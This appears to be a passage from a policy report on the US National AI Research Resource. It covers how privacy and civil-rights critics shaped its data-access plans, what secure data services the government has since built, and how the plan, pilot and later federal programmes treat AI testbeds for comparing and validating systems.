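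The NAIRR Task Force went ahead without a pause, but it proposed reviews of planned research, annual training for every user, and an Ethics Advisory Board to handle complaints. Its interim report had also proposed checking research results over the long term, as far as feasible, for violations of privacy and civil rights, but the final plan's section on privacy leaves this out. The draft bill would have required a process for auditing research done on the NAIRR, which is useful but does not clearly cover what a company does with a model afterwards.

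The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, objected to the interim report on different grounds. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) called for bans on harmful applications such as emotion recognition, and for every project to collect and use as little data as possible. EPIC argued that without specific prohibitions, the proposed charters and policies amounted to "administrative theater". It also opposed a non-government operator, which it thought would weaken the protection of rights.

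The final plan did part of what EPIC wanted. Like the draft bill, it includes a public list of projects. It also replaced the proposed board of governors with the Steering Committee of federal officials, though the Task Force said it did this to avoid conflicting instructions. But the plan kept the non-government operator and banned no applications. It set no rule of its own on how much data a project may use and referred the Operating Entity to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

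In Upturn's *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology’s Role in Discrimination*, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the NAIRR Task Force, which was making these decisions, had no civil-rights representation. The government did not add any members to fill the gap. The Task Force did hold a session on privacy and civil rights in December 2021, with speakers including the founder of Data & Society. It also consulted Harlan Yu of Upturn, but none of these outside experts had a vote on the plan.

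Supporters of wider access argued that restricting data also does harm, because it leaves public programmes unexamined and gives an advantage to companies with their own data. In a 2021 blueprint, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which had campaigned for the NAIRR, criticised the patchwork of agency rules and proposed tiers of access with common standards. Its co-director, Fei-Fei Li, sat on the Task Force. Nick Hart and Nancy Potok of the Data Foundation, a group that promotes the use of government data, had published a design for a national secure data service in 2020. The Task Force consulted both.

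The final plan had much in common with these proposals, including the tiers, the single application route and the reliance on the NSDS. But it gave the NAIRR no power to make an agency share data, so an agency that found the legal risk too high could keep refusing.

### What the government has built

The SAP portal, ResearchDataGov, opened in December 2022, shortly before the Task Force finished its work. The University of Michigan hosts it. Researchers can search the agencies' restricted datasets and apply for them in one place, which is easier than finding the right person at each agency. Each agency still decides whether to approve applications for its data and in what settings approved researchers may use it.

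The NAIRR pilot has had a secure track since January 2024, led by the NIH and the Department of Energy. Its task was to assemble examples of privacy-preserving resources, a more modest aim than providing the general service in the plan. The NSDS demonstration is also small: Congress authorised $9 million a year for it over five years, about 2 percent of the annual sum in the Task Force's draft bill. The NSF's statistical centre runs it as a series of projects that test methods such as synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones) and record linkage that hides people's identities.

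In July 2025 the Trump administration took up several of these ideas in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended secure computing environments, similar to the secure node, at the NSF and the Department of Energy for AI work on restricted federal data. It also recommended an online portal for the NSDS that would serve as a "front door" to such work, and called on the White House budget office to issue an overdue regulation under the 2018 evidence law. The regulation would make agencies presume that they should share data with the statistical agencies unless a law forbids it. The plan set no deadlines for these three measures.

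The Department of Energy's part was the first to advance, when President Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The order directs the department to build a secure AI platform for science that combines its supercomputers with federal and other datasets. It is mainly about scientific data and the national laboratories, and it does not change the confidentiality law that governs the statistical agencies' records. Researchers who want to train a model on those records still need the agency's approval.

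## Testbeds for comparing and validating AI systems

Testing how well a trained model works sometimes requires a physical site, such as a field for a weeding robot or a road for a driverless shuttle. The NAIRR Task Force wanted researchers whose institutions lack such facilities to be able to use testbeds elsewhere. It defined a testbed as a simulated, live or blended environment that supports research, prototyping, development and testing of AI applications. In a blended environment, a real car might drive around an empty track while its software reacts to simulated pedestrians.

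Besides the site, the definition of a testbed can include the hardware and software, the datasets and frameworks for evaluating results, and the people who run the testbed. Staff are included because a test track, for example, needs people to set up the sensors and stop a runaway vehicle. The draft bill has almost the same definition, but it counts the people who manage "an artificial intelligence application" instead of those who manage the testbed. This looks like a drafting error, but read literally, it excludes the staff who matter most.

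### Comparing methods

A comparison testbed measures whether a new method works better than others. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that research groups used in a competition to identify what each picture showed. In the 2012 competition, a neural network from the University of Toronto had the right label among its five best guesses for about 85 percent of the test photographs, while the runner-up managed about 74 percent. Both were tested on the same photographs and scored the same way, so other researchers could trust the comparison, and most image-recognition researchers soon switched to neural networks.

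Claims about an AI system's performance are hard to check without a shared test. The NAIRR Task Force noted in its interim report that AI researchers had measured their systems on internal or proprietary data, which made the results difficult for others to reproduce. The report described four types of comparison testbed.

| Type | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-book modelling | Researchers receive a public dataset, with one part for training and another for the final test | ImageNet |
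| Closed-book modelling | Researchers receive training data, and the organisers keep the test data hidden | Competitions on the website Kaggle |
| Simulation | Whole systems perceive, decide and act in a virtual world | RoboCup, a robot football contest |
| Real-world trials | Whole systems perform in a physical setting | The US military's driverless car challenge; the Illinois Autonomous Farm |

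Closed-book competitions often use one hidden test set for a public leaderboard during the contest and another for the final result, because an entry can top the leaderboard by luck. Suppose 1,000 entries are each right 80 percent of the time. On a test of 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of an entry's score is about 1.3 percentage points. If the entries' errors are independent, the top entry will probably score about 84 percent, but it would score around 80 percent on a new test.

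Simulation costs less than real-world trials and lets researchers run many scenarios, which narrows the margin of error. But a robot may learn to exploit a flaw in the simulation, such as a floor with too much grip, and then fall over on a real floor. Real-world trials avoid this problem, though they make small differences between methods harder to measure.

### Validating whole systems

A validation testbed helps developers decide whether a complete system is ready for the next stage of development. For example, a university team might want to move a driverless shuttle from a closed track to a quiet campus road, with a safety driver on board. The team decides in advance that the shuttle must fail to stop for fewer than one pedestrian in 100. The team then pulls a dummy across the track 300 times, and the shuttle stops every time. After n trials without a failure, the team can be 95 percent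 confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so 300 trials are just enough to show that the shuttle meets the requirement at that confidence level.

Winning a comparison would not have settled this, since a shuttle could beat all its rivals and still hit the dummy on one run in 20. Approving a finished product is much harder because, by the same arithmetic, the team would need about 300,000 clean runs if the limit were one failure in 100,000 crossings.

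The NAIRR Task Force limited validation on the NAIRR to early-stage research and translational research, which turns laboratory results into something people can use. It excluded validation of commercial products. This limit was sensible because companies might otherwise have treated time on a public testbed as an easy endorsement. But it would have been hard to apply, because startups and small businesses could also use the NAIRR, and a startup's early prototype often becomes its product.

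In its interim report, the Task Force had been stricter: it wanted the NAIRR to prioritize comparison testbeds and thought industry consortia and public bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were better placed to sponsor validation. The draft bill is closer to this earlier position than to the plan it accompanied. It would have required access to testbeds where researchers can "measure and benchmark engineering or algorithmic developments", which describes comparison, and its list of resources does not mention validation.

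### Connecting researchers to testbeds

With advice from outside scientists and technologists, the Operating Entity was to choose which testbeds to connect when the NAIRR opened. It also had to settle the interfaces, protocols and controls for each one, since the Task Force expected every testbed to have its own requirements. For example, a benchmark on a server may need only a login and a standard format for submitting models, while a farm robot needs rules about who may drive it remotely, when it must stop and who pays for damage.

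Researchers would find testbeds through a public catalogue that required no account. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates federal agencies' computing research, already ran an inventory of federally funded testbeds. The Operating Entity was to help NITRD extend the inventory to other testbeds, and could take it over if NITRD wished. The draft bill calls for a catalogue of "open" testbeds but does not define "open", which could mean free to use or merely open to applications.

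Creators could also share their testbeds through the AI data commons in exchange for other resources, and users could connect their own equipment. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force gave the example of control towers for autonomous drones that carry wireless cameras. The towers would stay in place and send data to the NAIRR for processing.

### No target and no budget line

The final plan has only about a page on testbeds. Unlike computing, testbeds had no numerical target and no budget line. The NAIRR Task Force based its cost estimate on computing and did not name testbeds among the items it added. The Operating Entity could have paid to connect some testbeds from its $10 million a year for the portal and resource integration, but that money also had to cover connecting the computers and data repositories.

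The launch plans were also inconsistent. In its passage on testbeds, the Task Force told the Operating Entity to decide which ones would be available during initial operations. But its list of what would be sufficient at launch includes only a portal, computing, a system for allocating resources and a way to publish data. The Operating Entity could therefore have opened without any testbeds and still satisfied the list.

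A capacity target would have been harder to set for testbeds than for computing. Researchers can usually move a job from one graphics processor to another, but someone who needs a wheat field can't use a wind tunnel instead. Physical sites also serve few people. A test track open for 2,000 hours a year has room for only 50 teams if each needs 40 hours. The Task Force also left open how many NAIRR credits researchers would need for an hour on such a track.

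Simulated testbeds would have been easier to plan for, and the NAIRR Task Force recognised in its interim report that they could support thousands of researchers. It wanted the NAIRR to provide infrastructure for simulations and for open-book and closed-book competitions. The NAIRR would also have employed testbed experts to help other agencies write calls for proposals, so that they did not build the same testbed twice. The Task Force named 11 existing testbeds that might be useful, including Georgia Tech's Robotarium, a laboratory for testing physical robots.

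None of this is in the final plan's passage on testbeds. The Task Force also left out its earlier warning that some competitions, such as those for self-driving cars, can exclude anyone without a lot of money. This omission is a weakness in a plan to widen access, because a college that can't afford a self-driving car would gain little from free time on a test track.

### The federal inventory since the plan

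NITRD's *AI R&D Testbed Inventory* covered 40 federally funded testbeds, which researchers could filter by host, funding agency, field of use and whether they were virtual or physical. NITRD last updated it on March 14, 2024. Visitors could suggest additions, but the inventory still covered only federally funded testbeds, so the expansion the Task Force wanted does not seem to have happened.

The inventory has since become harder to find. In April 2025, NITRD's *Publications* page still listed it among the resources. By October 2026, the only item under the same heading was a guide to internships, scholarships and training. The inventory was a directory that helped outside researchers find a testbed, but they still had to arrange access with the host.

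### What the pilot offers

The NAIRR pilot gives outside researchers access to testbeds, but mostly ones for computing hardware. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, which has specialised machines from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. The pilot also offers Neocortex, a Pittsburgh system with two Cerebras machines, and Voyager, a San Diego system with 336 Intel processors designed for training AI.

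Researchers based in the United States can apply for access at any time with a proposal of under three pages, and successful applicants hear within three months. Someone who only wants to try out a machine can apply for a start-up project of up to three months, and reviewers consider these applications within two weeks.

Researchers can use these machines to learn whether a model runs faster or more cheaply on unusual hardware, but not whether a robot can cross a street. Agencies often use "testbed" to mean this kind of machine. The Department of Energy (DOE) provides AI testbeds for exploring "novel hardware, software, and algorithms", and NSF has funded "Innovative Prototypes/Testbeds" under a programme for advanced computing systems. The Task Force's definition of a testbed is broad enough to include such machines, since a new algorithm may depend on a new chip. But the Task Force had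 separately asked for at least one experimental machine in its computing plans, and the pilot's testbeds mainly meet that request.

Two of the pilot's other resources come closer to the Task Force's idea of a testbed. FABRIC lets researchers experiment on a distributed network of computers, and SAGE runs AI on devices near the sensors that collect the data. The Task Force had suggested in its interim report that SAGE might benefit from joining the NAIRR.

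Researchers have also used the pilot's computers to run a testbed for comparing AI systems. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes KnotGym, a simulated environment from Cornell University in which AI systems look at images of ropes and try to tie, untie or rearrange knots. The systems did well at simple untying but worse as the knots became more complex. The pilot requires its users to make research products openly available, so other groups should be able to test their own systems on the same knots.

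The pilot's permanent successor may not do much more for testbeds than the pilot did. NSF's 2025 call for bids to run the NAIRR Operations Center included AI testbeds in its definition of NAIRR resources, but set the centre no milestones for them. The centre can't use its award to buy research hardware or hold competitions for new resources. It can therefore connect only testbeds that somebody else funds, and it has no specific obligation to look for them.

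### Real-world test beds and the AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House called for testbeds outside the computer room. Its *AI Action Plan* directs the Department of Energy and NSF to invest in them in agriculture, transportation, health care and other sectors. NSF soon made its first awards, which Brooks (2025) reported on August 7 in *NSF Awards Grants to Universities for AI Test Beds*. According to NSF, the planning grants came to over $2 million. They include:

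- a Rutgers project to add AI to COSMOS, a wireless network testbed in West Harlem
- a Cornell project to test farming technology in real growing conditions
- a University of Maryland, Baltimore County, project on disaster response, using robots, sensors and live data
- a University of Michigan project to test self-driving cars and drones in complete driving scenarios at its Mcity site

These projects are much closer to what the Task Force had in mind, and COSMOS was one of the 11 testbeds it had named in 2022. But they do not yet give outside researchers access. Planning grants support the development of a testbed, and NSF's announcement does not explain how other researchers would apply to use one. The sums are also small. Split equally among these four projects alone, $2 million would give each $500,000, and NSF funded others as well. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF official who co-chaired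 the Task Force in its first months, described the programme as a foundation for what "could become essential infrastructure".

NSF also has a more commercial aim than the Task Force did. It wants researchers in universities and industry to prototype AI systems and bring them to market. The Task Force also supported translational work, but it did not want the NAIRR to validate commercial products, a limit that NSF's announcement does not set.

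The White House also proposed an "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Department of Defense. DefenseScoop (2025) reported it as one of several measures to help the armed forces adopt AI faster. Universities might eventually take part, but the proposal is meant to serve the military rather than widen access to research.

A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, includes an interagency programme to facilitate AI testbeds. It groups the programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that evaluates AI systems, rather than with the NAIRR. The Task Force wanted researchers to find testbeds and computing time through a single portal, but under the bill they might have to apply to a separate office for each.
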